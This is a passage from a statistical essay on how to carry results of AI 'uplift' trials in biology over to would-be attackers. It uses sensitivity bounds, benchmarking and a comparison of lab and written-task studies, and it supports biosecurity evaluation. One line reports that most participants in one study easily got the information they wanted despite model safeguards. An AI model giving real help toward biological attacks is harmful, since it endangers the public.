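The straight line is also only an approximation, and it can give impossible answers when the outcome is success or failure. For example, persistent attackers who succeed 80% of the time without AI can gain at most 20 percentage points, but the formula can give a larger gain. In simulations by Asiaee and colleagues that satisfied their assumptions, the interval without sampling error always contained the true effect when Γ was at least the true strength, and never when Γ was lower. In another simulation, where the strength varied with a measured trait, the interval contained the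 true effect less than 95% of the time even at the highest limit they report.

### Shares of variation instead of points

Points per standard deviation are hard to judge for a trait like secrecy, which has no natural scale. Asiaee and colleagues therefore also express the two quantities as shares of variation, called *partial R²* values. One is the share of the variation in people's gains that the hidden trait explains among people with the same measured traits. The other is the share of the variation in group membership (who is a volunteer and who is an attacker) that it explains among the same people. If strength and imbalance do not depend on the measured traits, the error is at most

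σ √( R²_gain × R²_group / [s(1 − s)(1 − R²_X)] )

where σ is the standard deviation of the gains among people with the same measured traits, s is the share of volunteers in a combined dataset of volunteers and attackers, and R²_X is the share of variation in group membership that the measured traits already explain.

The *robustness value* is the smallest product of the two partial R² values that would produce an error of a given size. In the cell task, suppose that the dataset has equal numbers of volunteers and attackers, that the measured traits don't help predict who is an attacker, and that AI never turns a success into a failure. Then 13.6% of people gain 100 points from AI and everyone else gains nothing, so σ is 34 points. An error of 13.6 points, enough to eliminate the estimated gain, requires a product of 0.25 × (13.6 ÷ 34)², or about 0.04. A trait that explained 20% of each kind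 of variation would be just strong enough to produce that error.

The limits of Γ = 10 and Λ = 1.5 look more demanding on this scale. With standard deviations from the combined dataset, they correspond to a trait that explains 9% of the variation in gains and 56% of the variation in who is an attacker.

Robustness values have two weaknesses here. No trial can measure σ, because nobody can observe one person's result both with and without AI. The cell-task results are also compatible with AI turning failure into success for 45% of people and success into failure for 31%. In that case σ is 86 points, the robustness value falls to 0.006, and a trait that explained only 8% of each kind of variation could eliminate the gain. (A formula that Asiaee and colleagues offer as an upper bound on σ gives only 68 points, because it leaves out the possibility that the people who succeed with AI tend to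 be those who would fail without it.)

The robustness value also depends on the ratio of volunteers to attackers in the combined dataset. When no such dataset exists, the analyst has to invent the ratio. With nine volunteers for every attacker, the robustness value falls from 0.04 to 0.014, even though the volunteers and attackers themselves have not changed. The interval τ_X ± ΓΛ does not depend on the ratio if the analyst measures the trait in volunteers' standard deviations.

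### How much is known about the trait

The number of assumptions an analyst has to make depends on where researchers have measured the trait:

| Trait measured in | Analyst must assume |
|---|---|
| The trial but not attackers | Attackers' average |
| Attackers but not the trial | Strength of the trait and volunteers' average |
| Neither | Strength of the trait and the imbalance |

If the trial recorded the trait, researchers can estimate how strongly it affects the gain. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* sets out a method for this case. The analyst models how the gain varies with each trait, inserts a range of plausible averages for the target population, and plots the resulting effects. Suppose each standard deviation of earlier AI use adds 4 points to a person's gain, and the attackers' average is between one standard deviation below the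 volunteers' and two above. The uplift would then be between 13.6 − 4 = 9.6 and 13.6 + 8 = 21.6 points. Readers can pick their own value within the range. The method works with summary figures for the target population, so it is easier to use for attackers than methods that need individual records.

The paper also recommends treating a trait as an effect modifier when its estimated influence is sizeable but not statistically significant, because trials usually have too few participants to show whether such an influence is real. By this advice, the inconclusive tests by Hong and colleagues do not justify leaving earlier AI use out of the analysis.

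Case histories may record things that a trial did not, such as whether an attacker worked alone. In *Accounting for Missing Covariates in Heterogeneous Treatment Estimation*, Yamin, Sharma and colleagues (2024) calculate what this information implies about each type of person. Suppose that 80% of a group work alone and that the group's average gain is 13.6 points. The other 20% must have an average gain between −100 and 100 points, so the average gain of those who work alone must be between (13.6 − 20) ÷ 0.8 = −8 and (13.6 + 20) ÷ 0.8 = 42 points. The data do not narrow the range for the 20% who work with others.

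The method assumes that the unmeasured trait is equally common among volunteers and attackers with the same measured traits, so accounting for it does not change the average uplift estimated for attackers. The bounds are therefore useful for finding out which kinds of attacker AI might help most, but they do not show how far off the overall average could be. The assumption would be false if every volunteer worked alone but some attackers worked in teams.

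Persistence may be unmeasured in both groups. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, deals with this case without assuming a straight line. A missing trait matters because it makes the weights wrong, so Huang compares the weights an analyst used with the ideal ones that would have included the trait. The error in the estimate is

ρ √( var(w) × R² / (1 − R²) × σ² )

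where var(w) is the variance of the weights used, R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the missing trait, ρ is the correlation between the errors in the weights and people's gains, and σ² is the variance of the gains. R² must lie between 0 and 1 and ρ between −1 and 1. The success rates in the two arms limit σ², so the analyst can work with its highest possible value.

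Huang tests the method on a job-training experiment from the late 1980s that ran at 16 sites in the United States. The original researchers said they might have missed motivation as a trait. After weighting, data from 636 women in Omaha gave an estimate that training raised women's earnings at the other 15 sites by $1,360. To reduce this estimate to zero, a missing trait would have to account for 41% of the variation in both the ideal weights and the gains. The actual effect at the other sites was $1,250, so the conclusion that training raised earnings was correct. However, weighting barely improved the estimate, which was about $1,110 (or $140 too low) before weighting and $110 too high after it.

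Adjusting for a rough measure of a missing trait removes part of the error. Colnet and colleagues show that if the measure equals the true trait plus random noise, the fraction of the error that remains equals the fraction of the measure's variance that comes from noise. If noise made up half the variance in a questionnaire score for persistence, adjusting for that score would reduce a 15-point error to 7.5 points. The analyst would need to know the attackers' average score to make this adjustment.

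### Methods that name no trait

An analyst who suspects that attackers differ from volunteers but cannot say how may prefer to assume the size of the difference directly. Dahabreh and colleagues do this with *bias functions*. Each arm's bias function is the average outcome of participants minus the average outcome of outsiders with the same measured traits. Subtracting the control arm's function from the treatment arm's gives −δ.

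They demonstrate the method with a hepatitis C trial, treating one medical centre as the trial and another as the outside population. The outcome was platelet count. The estimated effect at the second centre would change sign only if the treatment effects at the two centres differed by at least 25 to 30 units among patients with the same measured traits. Average outcomes across all ten centres in the trial varied by 40 units with treatment and 56 without, and they used this variation to decide which values to try.

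Dahabreh and colleagues also suggest looking at how much effects vary between measured subgroups. Righetti assumes gains that differ by 19 points between biology PhDs and people without relevant degrees, so the earlier 5-point limit on δ may be too low.

Bias functions work best for outcomes without a maximum or minimum. They work badly for rare successes, because subtracting 2 points from a 1% chance gives a negative probability. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, solve this by changing the odds instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In each arm, the analyst multiplies the volunteers' odds by a chosen factor, written e^η, to get the attackers' odds. The result always converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%. For the cell task:

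| Assumption about attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as volunteers | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 |
| Odds 5 times as high in both arms | 86.1% | 91.7% | 5.6 |
| Odds 1.34 times as high without AI, and divided by 1.34 with it | 62.3% | 62.3% | 0 |
| Odds divided by 1.34 without AI, and 1.34 times as high with it | 48.0% | 74.7% | 26.7 |

If attackers are much more capable than volunteers in both arms, the gain falls by more than half because they have less room to improve, but it cannot become negative. Much smaller differences eliminate or double the gain if they go in opposite directions in the two arms. Dahabreh and colleagues use opposite differences like these to represent unmeasured effect modifiers.

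The method has been applied to a heart surgery study in which 780 eligible patients joined the trial and 1,319 did not. Results for the patients outside the trial were more sensitive to the chosen factors than results for all eligible patients, because the full group included the trial's own patients. Estimates for attackers are similarly sensitive, because no attackers took part in the uplift trial.

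Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, limit the density ratio for hidden characteristics. Among people with the same measured traits, a hidden characteristic that affects results must be between 1/K and K times as common among attackers as among volunteers, where the analyst chooses K. This is equivalent to limiting an odds ratio, so that learning a person's hidden characteristic can multiply or divide the odds that they are an attacker by at most K.

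The analyst then lets every volunteer's weight vary by a factor of up to K in either direction and uses a linear program to find the highest and lowest possible uplift. If the weights must also average 1 in each arm, the ranges for the cell task are:

| K | Uplift in points, no further assumptions | Uplift in points, AI never harms anyone's performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.4 to 20.9 | 12.3 to 14.9 |
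| 1.2 | −0.1 to 27.7 | 11.3 to 16.3 |
| 1.5 | −16.9 to 42.4 | 9.0 to 20.4 |
| 2 | −40.0 to 56.8 | 6.8 to 27.1 |

Without further assumptions, a hidden characteristic only 1.2 times as common among attackers as among volunteers could eliminate the gain. In this extreme case, AI would have to make many people fail who would otherwise have succeeded. If AI never does this, the people it helps make up 13.6% of volunteers, and if they are K times as common among attackers, the uplift is K times as large.

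Nie and colleagues narrow the ranges by requiring the new weights to reproduce the known averages of the measured traits in the target population. For example, if a treatment works best for young people and the trial and target populations have the same age distribution, the worst case can no longer be a population with too many young people. This method requires knowing the target population, so for attackers it would depend on the assumed mix. Nie and colleagues recommend trying a wide range of limits with advice from experts.

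*A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* criticises earlier methods for working only with continuous outcomes, needing data on the missing trait, or relying on many parameters or ones that are hard to interpret. Parameters that describe no particular trait are especially hard to discuss with terrorism experts, who may know whether attackers tend to be patient but have no opinion about an odds ratio of 1.2. These methods may be most useful as a check after the analyst has considered every trait that anyone can name.

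### Attackers unlike any volunteer

Like ordinary reweighting, the methods of Huang and of Nie and colleagues work only if every type of attacker also appears in the trial. Researchers cannot check this for traits they have not observed in the target population, according to the paper on modifiers measured only in the trial.

Let π be the share of attackers who are unlike any volunteer. If τ_in is the average uplift of the other attackers and τ_out is the average uplift of those outside the trial's range, then

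τ_Q = (1 − π) τ_in + π τ_out

Without further assumptions, τ_out could be anything from −100 to 100 points. The uplift is therefore (1 − π) τ_in plus or minus 100π points, so each percentage point of such attackers adds one point of uncertainty on each side. If τ_in is 13.6 points:

| Attackers unlike any volunteer | No further assumptions | AI does not harm their performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.6 | 13.6 |
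| 5% | 7.9 to 17.9 | 12.9 to 17.9 |
| 10% | 2.2 to 22.2 | 12.2 to 22.2 |
| 25% | −14.8 to 35.2 | 10.2 to 35.2 |
| 50% | −43.2 to 56.8 | 6.8 to 56.8 |

The lower bound reaches zero when about 12% of attackers are unlike any volunteer. Assuming that AI does not harm performance removes the lower half of each range but leaves the upper half unchanged, so it does not help show that uplift is small. Showing that requires knowing how often the attackers who are unlike any volunteer would succeed without AI. If these attackers are expert teams that already succeed 80% of the time, their gain is at most 20 points. With π at 10%, the upper bound would then fall from 22.2 to 14.2 points.

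These bounds require only that AI does not reduce the unfamiliar attackers' average success. The right-hand column of the table for K needs the stronger assumption that AI never causes someone to fail who would have succeeded without it. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the stronger assumption. The AI arm did better at 21 of the 22 monitored steps but worse at completing one of the tasks, in which the models often gave volunteers incorrect information. The worse result on that task could be due to chance.

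A range for τ_in widens in the same way. If a hidden trait means the uplift for attackers who resemble volunteers could be anywhere from −1.4 to 28.6 points, and the other 10% of attackers resemble no volunteer, the range for all attackers is −11.3 to 35.7 points.

### Comparing a hidden trait with measured ones

All of these methods need limits, which analysts usually choose by *benchmarking*. The analyst leaves out a measured trait, calculates how much error this would cause, and asks whether a hidden trait could plausibly cause more. Asiaee and colleagues give an example in which the robustness value is 0.04 and the product of the partial R² values for age, the strongest measured trait, is 0.02. A hidden trait would need a product twice as large as age's to reverse the conclusion.

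Even with good data, the raw figure has to be adjusted because, as Huang points out, leaving out a measured trait changes the total variation as well as the part due to that trait. In the job-training experiment, a raw value of 0.25 for race becomes 0.20. After this adjustment, eliminating the effect of training would take a missing trait that causes an error 2.2 times as large as leaving out race would, or 2.8 times as large as leaving out age would.

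For attackers, benchmarking can inform only one of the two quantities. A trial can show how strongly laboratory training changes the gain from AI, but researchers would need a sample of attackers to compare with the volunteers before they could calculate the imbalance. Huang could make this kind of comparison between women in Omaha and women at the other sites. Without a sample of attackers, analysts have to calculate the imbalance from the same assumed attacker mix they are trying to test.

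In the two-group example, training adds 18 points to the gain, and 10% of volunteers are trained. The error from ignoring training depends on the assumed share of trained attackers:

| Assumed share of attackers who are trained | Imbalance | Error from ignoring training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 0.4 | 7.2 points |
| 90% | 0.8 | 14.4 points |

"No hidden trait matters more than training" could therefore mean an error of up to 1.8 points or up to 14.4. The difference between volunteers and attackers also depends partly on whom the researchers choose to admit. If a trial accepts only beginners and some attackers are experts, the two groups will differ greatly in training, but we can't infer from this how much they are likely to differ in patience.

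Estimates of a trait's strength are also uncertain. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the margin of error would be roughly 15 points per standard deviation in either direction. Very roughly, an estimated strength of 12 points would produce the inconclusive result they found for earlier AI use. A limit of Γ = 10 is therefore not an extreme assumption, although the trial gives no good evidence that any trait is that strong.

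Benchmarking also assumes that the measured traits are a fair guide to the unmeasured ones. Researchers tend to record what a short questionnaire can capture, such as education and experience. Willingness to work in secret for a year is harder to measure, and it may differ more between attackers and volunteers than anything on the questionnaire. Experts can still use a benchmark to explain their views, for example by saying they expect patience to matter half as much as training. The analyst should then report strength and imbalance separately and say which came from data.

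### When errors add up or cancel

The assumed mix may be wrong at the same time as a hidden trait distorts the gains within each group. The total error is then

Σ [q_true(x) − q_assumed(x)] τ(x) + Σ q_true(x) β(x) Δ(x)

The left-hand sum is the error from the mix, and the right-hand sum is the error from the hidden trait. Each can be positive or negative. In the two-group example, the analyst assumes that half of attackers are trained and that trained attackers are as persistent as trained volunteers, and so estimates an uplift of 11 points. The true uplift could be:

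| Trained attackers who are persistent | 30% of attackers trained | 50% trained | 70% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 50%, as among volunteers | 7.4 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

If 70% of attackers are trained but few of them are persistent, the two errors nearly cancel, and the analyst's estimate of 11 points is close to the true value of 10.4 only by luck. If 70% are trained and most of them are persistent, the true uplift is 18.8 points. The estimate is then 7.8 points too low, which is more than the sum of the 3.6 and 3 points that the errors would cause separately. The combined error is larger because persistence matters only among trained people in this example, and there are more of them than the analyst assumed.

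Some of Righetti's experts suggested that people are more inclined to attempt what they expect to achieve. If so, attackers are likely to be better educated than the analyst thinks, and also more capable than volunteers with the same education. If capable people gain more from AI, overlooking either difference would make the estimate too low. The errors could instead cancel if people with little training attempt an attack only when they are exceptionally persistent. An analyst who overestimated the share of trained attackers would make the estimate too high, while ignoring the persistence of untrained attackers would make it too low.

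An analyst who doesn't know how the two errors are related should calculate the uplift for every combination of them, which here gives a range of 5.6 to 18.8 points. If the analyst instead assumed the errors were independent and combined them in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of their squares, the range would be about 6.3 to 15.7 points and would leave out the case in which both errors make the estimate too low.

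## How far do the results of published trials carry over?

The cell-task figures used so far come from the trial by Hong and colleagues. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes it as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field. The published results show how the effect of AI varied with experience, so an analyst can try to apply them to attackers.

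### Results for novices in a laboratory

The 153 volunteers spent eight weeks on five tasks that used harmless materials and together imitated the laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the group with AI would have made the rates almost equal.

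| Task | Uplift in points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks together | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells (central) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (central) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (central) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
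| Pipetting exercise | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |

The interval for every uplift estimate includes zero. The benefit of AI was clearest in the cell task, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm, and the AI arm finished about six days earlier on average.

The work was harder than the researchers had expected. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the central tasks. At the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It still provides evidence against large effects for these volunteers and models, because its interval excludes the gain of 10 percentage points that Righetti's scenario assumed for people with STEM bachelor's degrees.

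Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, in which the result for each task partly informed the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that the true ratio is above 1. They chose this analysis after the trial ended, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. Its prediction also applies to new people from the same population as the volunteers, not to attackers.

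If the ratio of 1.42 nevertheless applied to all three of Righetti's groups, AI would raise the share of would-be attackers who succeed in the laboratory from 0.64% to 0.91%, a gain of 0.27 percentage points. The ends of the ratio's interval give changes of −0.17 and 1.04 points. All of these are well below the 3.3 points in Righetti's scenario, which assumed that AI would multiply success by 10 or 11 for everyone except PhDs.

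### Which attackers the volunteers resemble

The researchers advertised at universities in the Boston area, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. They accepted adults who were free for the whole eight weeks and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The volunteers were about 24 years old on average, and half studied a biological subject.

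| Highest education completed | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary school | 11 | 11 |
| Some university, no degree | 49 | 46 |
| Associate degree (two years) | 5 | 2 |
| Bachelor's degree | 3 | 12 |
| Master's degree | 4 | 3 |
| Doctorate | 0 | 0 |
| Not known | 4 | 3 |

No participant had a doctorate, and the limit on experience would have excluded almost anyone with a PhD in laboratory biology. Only 22 had a bachelor's or master's degree, seven of them in the control arm. An estimate of uplift in the cell task from those 22 alone would have a margin of error of about 45 percentage points.

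Most of the others belong to the third of Righetti's groups, the 200 million people with neither a biology PhD nor a STEM degree. But biology students in Boston are not typical of that group. Many of these volunteers will soon have STEM degrees, so they may be more like the second group.

The lack of PhDs among the volunteers adds little uncertainty if the mix of would-be attackers in Righetti's model is right. PhDs are 1.7% of that mix, and their uplift must lie between −100 and 100 points. If everyone else gained as much as the volunteers did, the average uplift on the main outcome would be between 0.983 × (−9.9) − 1.7 = −11.4 points and 0.983 × 6.9 + 1.7 = 8.5 points. This extends the volunteers' range of −9.9 to 6.9 by less than two points at each end. If PhDs were 10% of attackers, it would extend the range by about nine points at each end. The calculation also assumes that the other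 98% of attackers are like the volunteers, which is doubtful.

Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues heavily discounted results from novices when applying them to the real world. They predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. The risk would double if a quarter of it came from people whose chances of success rose fivefold and AI left the rest unchanged, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but their answer implies that novices account for only part of the danger.

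### How experience changed the effect

Hong and colleagues looked for effect modifiers only in the cell task, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They measured the effect of AI with an *odds ratio*, the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. In the AI arm, 53 people succeeded and 24 failed, and in the control arm, 42 succeeded and 34 failed. The odds ratio is therefore (53 ÷ 24) ÷ (42 ÷ 34), or about 1.79.

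The estimates suggest that AI helped experienced people less. Each additional standard deviation of biology experience multiplies the odds ratio by 0.68, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 1.36. Each standard deviation of earlier AI use, as reported by the volunteers, multiplies it by 0.57, with an interval of 0.28 to 1.16. For attackers who are z standard deviations more experienced in biology than the average volunteer, the odds ratio is therefore

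1.79 × 0.68^z

The ranges in the table use the ends of the two intervals:

| Attackers compared with the average volunteer | Odds ratio, by biology experience | Odds ratio, by earlier AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| One standard deviation higher | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.4) | 1.02 (0.50 to 2.1) |
| Two standard deviations higher | 0.83 (0.21 to 3.3) | 0.58 (0.14 to 2.4) |

An odds ratio of 0.83 means that AI slightly reduces the chance of success. In the control arm, each standard deviation of biology experience multiplied the odds of success by about 1.21, so people two standard deviations above average would succeed about 64% of the time without AI. With AI, they would succeed about 60% of the time, an uplift of −4.5 points. Odds ratios from 0.21 to 3.3 correspond to uplifts from −37 to 21 points. The trial's best evidence on experience is therefore compatible with AI either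 seriously hindering more experienced attackers or helping them considerably.

These ranges understate the uncertainty because they treat the starting value of 1.79 as exact, although its 95% interval runs from about 0.92 to 3.5. If the errors in the starting value and the multiplier are independent, including both widens the range for attackers two standard deviations more experienced from 0.21–3.3 to about 0.18–3.8. The change is small because the calculation applies the multiplier twice, so the multiplier's error already accounts for most of the uncertainty.

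Extrapolating to people more experienced than the volunteers is a bigger problem. Experience was scored from 0 to 30, but the volunteers averaged just under 5, with a standard deviation of about 5, and 84% of them scored 10 or less. "Two standard deviations more experienced" therefore means a score of about 14, which is still below the middle of the scale. For a working scientist with a score of 25, more than four standard deviations above the average volunteer, the same formula gives an odds ratio between about 0.02 and 7, a range too wide to be useful.

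Even the central estimate for that scientist would depend on a trend among beginners also holding for people with far more experience. A trial of beginners can't detect whether the trend reverses later. For example, a person might benefit less from AI after a first month in a laboratory, because they no longer need basic instructions, but more after ten years, because they can recognise bad advice.

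An analyst also cannot combine the two traits by multiplying 0.68 by 0.57. Hong and colleagues estimated the two multipliers in separate models, so if experienced volunteers tended to use AI more, each multiplier may partly reflect the other trait.

### Why a trial can miss a modifier

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the effect could still differ between subgroups. If biology experience made no difference to the effect, an estimate at least this far from 1 would occur about 27% of the time. But the interval of 0.34 to 1.36 also includes a multiplier of 0.5, which would halve the odds ratio with each additional standard deviation of biology experience.

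Modifiers are hard to detect because their effects are differences between differences. Suppose researchers split the volunteers in half by experience and calculate the uplift in each half. Each estimate uses half as many people as the overall one, so its variance (the square of its standard error) is twice as large. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate and twice its standard error.

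In the cell task, the standard error is about 7.8 points for the overall uplift and would be about 15.5 points for the difference in uplift between two halves of the volunteers. The observed difference would have to be about 30 points to be statistically significant, although the average gain was only 13.6 points. A trial would need about 2,900 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. The actual trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti, who helped run the trial, in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

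The entry rules made it harder to detect which traits affected volunteers' results. If a trait hardly varies among volunteers, its effect will barely show in their results, even if it matters a lot elsewhere. A trial of a few hundred people with widely different amounts of training would reveal more about the effect of training than a trial of thousands of beginners.

Even if experience does not change the odds ratio, uplift in percentage points can still vary with experience, because it depends on how likely a person is to succeed without AI. With an odds ratio of 1.79, a person who would succeed half the time without AI gains about 14 points, but a person who would succeed 90% of the time gains about 4.

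### Trials of written tasks

AI appears much more helpful in a study published the same month. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert results.

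The contrast with the laboratory trial is smaller in percentage points. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary, puts novices' accuracy on the written problems at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. That gain of 12 points is slightly less than the 13.6 points in the cell task, where the ratio was only 1.25. The ratio was so much higher on the written problems partly because novices without AI got almost everything wrong.

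This study can't show how uplift varies with a person's background. Ten people without technical backgrounds answered written questions, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. Another 47 people with STEM backgrounds and programming experience did long coding problems, and most did only one. Any difference in uplift between the groups could be due to the people or the problems. The results for the written questions also depend on only ten people, however many questions each answered.

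Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people who are more skilled at using the models might gain more. In the laboratory trial, however, people who had used AI more beforehand appeared to gain less, although that estimate was very uncertain. Both findings could be true if people can do well on written questions by simply accepting the model's answer but must recognize wrong answers to do well in the laboratory.

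Other researchers have tested people with more training, mostly on written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the result as at most a mild gain that was not statistically significant. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, AI raised the experts' scores by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The experts gained more than the students, the opposite of the pattern that Hong and colleagues estimated for biology experience, but neither study had enough people to establish how experience affects the gain. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written planning task with its model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.37 with the internet alone.

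*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares its own study with earlier ones, which had mixed results. A RAND exercise with 15 teams found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of its models, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. The only other physical trial in this group, the Los Alamos pilot *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had ten participants and no significant result.

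| Trial | People | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Novices | Written | 2.53 and 1.70 times the score |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Physical | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Written and coding | 4.16 times as accurate |
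| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Physical | No significant difference on the main outcome |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Biologists with PhDs | Written | 0.64 compared with 0.37 |

Some studies that mention uplift don't measure it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning exercise in which ten people used the AI model Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The Beam group scored 0.4 on average and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, but the difference was not significant, and one participant's unusual result had a large influence. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But all the participants used AI, so the comparison cannot show how much either model helped.

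### Whether pooling the trials narrows the range

Combining two trials that measure the same effect reduces sampling error. If the trial by Hong and colleagues were repeated identically, with the same result in the cell task, combining the two would narrow the 95% interval from about −2 to 28 points down to about 3 to 24 points, but the estimate would still be for people who volunteer for laboratory trials in Boston.

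Pooling trials that measured different tasks can produce a precise average that describes none of them. Suppose an analyst averages the ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task and the ratio of 4.16 for computer tasks, using the usual weights, which favour the more precise estimate. The combined ratio is 2.8, with an interval of 1.9 to 4.1. This interval is proportionally narrower than either original interval, yet both original estimates lie outside it.

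It is better to treat the gap between the two trials as evidence about how the setting changes uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reasonably concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But the trials also differed in many other ways that could have contributed to the gap. In one, people had eight weeks and models without safety filters. In the other, they had hours and a wide range of models with their usual safeguards, although 89.6% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. One trial counted completed laboratory tasks and the other counted correct answers.

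### One comparison fewer than the number of trials

Boyarsky and colleagues separate traits of individuals, which vary within each trial, from features of the setting, which are the same for everyone in it. A trial whose volunteers differ in age can show how age changes the effect. But if everyone works alone, researchers can estimate the effect of working in a team only by comparing that trial with another in which people work in teams.

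Each trial provides one average effect, adjusted for its mix of people. Comparing one of S trials with each of the others gives S − 1 comparisons. If more than S − 1 features of the setting might matter, many explanations fit the results equally well. Enrolling more people makes each average more precise but does not add a comparison.

They illustrate this with two imaginary sites that differ in two features. Translated into uplift, with the numbers multiplied by ten, their example looks like this:

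| | AI model | People in a team | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | Older | 1 | 10 |
| Trial B | One generation newer | 2 | 22 |
| Lone attacker | One generation newer | 1 | 10 + effect of a newer model |
| Team of three attackers | Two generations newer | 3 | 34 |

The trials show that a newer model and a second person together add 12 points, but not how much each adds. The newer model might add 12 and the second person nothing, or the model might add 30 and the second person take away 18. The trials therefore don't establish the uplift for a lone attacker with the newer model.

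If each new model generation and each extra person always adds a fixed amount, the predicted uplift for a team of three with a model two generations newer is exactly 10 + 2 × 12 = 34 points. That is a strong assumption for AI models. The analyst doesn't need to separate the effects of team size and model generation, because the two change together in the same proportion as they did between the trials. This is true even though the team is further from both trials than the lone attacker is. Whether trials can predict a new setting therefore depends on whether it combines features as the trials did, not just on how similar it looks.

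Assumptions can narrow the range for the lone attacker. If neither the newer model nor the second person can change uplift by more than 10 points, the newer model must add between 2 and 10 of the 12 points that separate the trials, because the second person can add at most 10. The lone attacker's uplift then lies between 12 and 20 points. If trial B had found an uplift of 35 points, the difference would have been 25 points. The two features could add at most 20 under this limit, so the analyst would know that the limit was wrong.

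### A test with small loans

Boyarsky and colleagues tried their method on seven experiments, each in a different country, that gave households access to small loans. They predicted each country's result from the other six and compared the prediction with the experiment's actual result. The lending programmes differed in interest rate, loan size and how lenders promoted the loans. These three features, their squares and their interactions made nine terms for the setting, but there were only five comparisons, so four combinations of terms were left undetermined.

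In Bosnia and in Morocco, the experiments had found almost the same average increase in household revenue, 79.8 and 80.9 units. The predictions were very different. The table shows the width of the range as the researchers added assumptions in turn:

| Assumptions | Bosnia | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| No feature has an effect above a fixed limit | About 4,800 | About 9,300 |
| Higher interest rates do not make access to loans more beneficial | About 4,400 | About 6,500 |
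| No square or interaction has a larger effect than any single feature | 90 | About 6,400 |

After the last step, the range for Bosnia was 37 to 127, which is entirely positive and contains the true result. The range for Morocco was −1,653 to 4,763, which doesn't show whether loans raised or lowered revenue. Compared with Bosnia's, Morocco's lending conditions were much further outside the combinations seen in the other countries.

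The success in Bosnia is fragile. The last assumption narrows the range so much there because one feature, the interest rate, had an estimated effect near zero, and the assumption requires every square and interaction to be at least as small. A more natural version, which compares each interaction only with the two features that make it up, barely narrowed the range and left the direction of the effect unknown. Removing any one of the other six countries also left the direction unknown. The range of 37 to 127 also ignores sampling error, and the 95% limits that account for this error run from −1,070 to 1,407.

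The estimates even depended on how the researchers divided the data for their calculations. In four of seven random divisions, no set of effects was consistent with both the data and the assumptions. This was a relatively favourable case, since all seven experiments studied the same kind of programme and used a common measure of revenue.

### Counting the differences between uplift trials

The seven uplift trials in the earlier table provide six comparisons at most. They differ in at least six ways that could change uplift:

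- physical or written tasks
- the generation of AI model
- whether the model's safeguards were active
- the time allowed
- whether people worked alone or in teams
- the level of training that the researchers admitted

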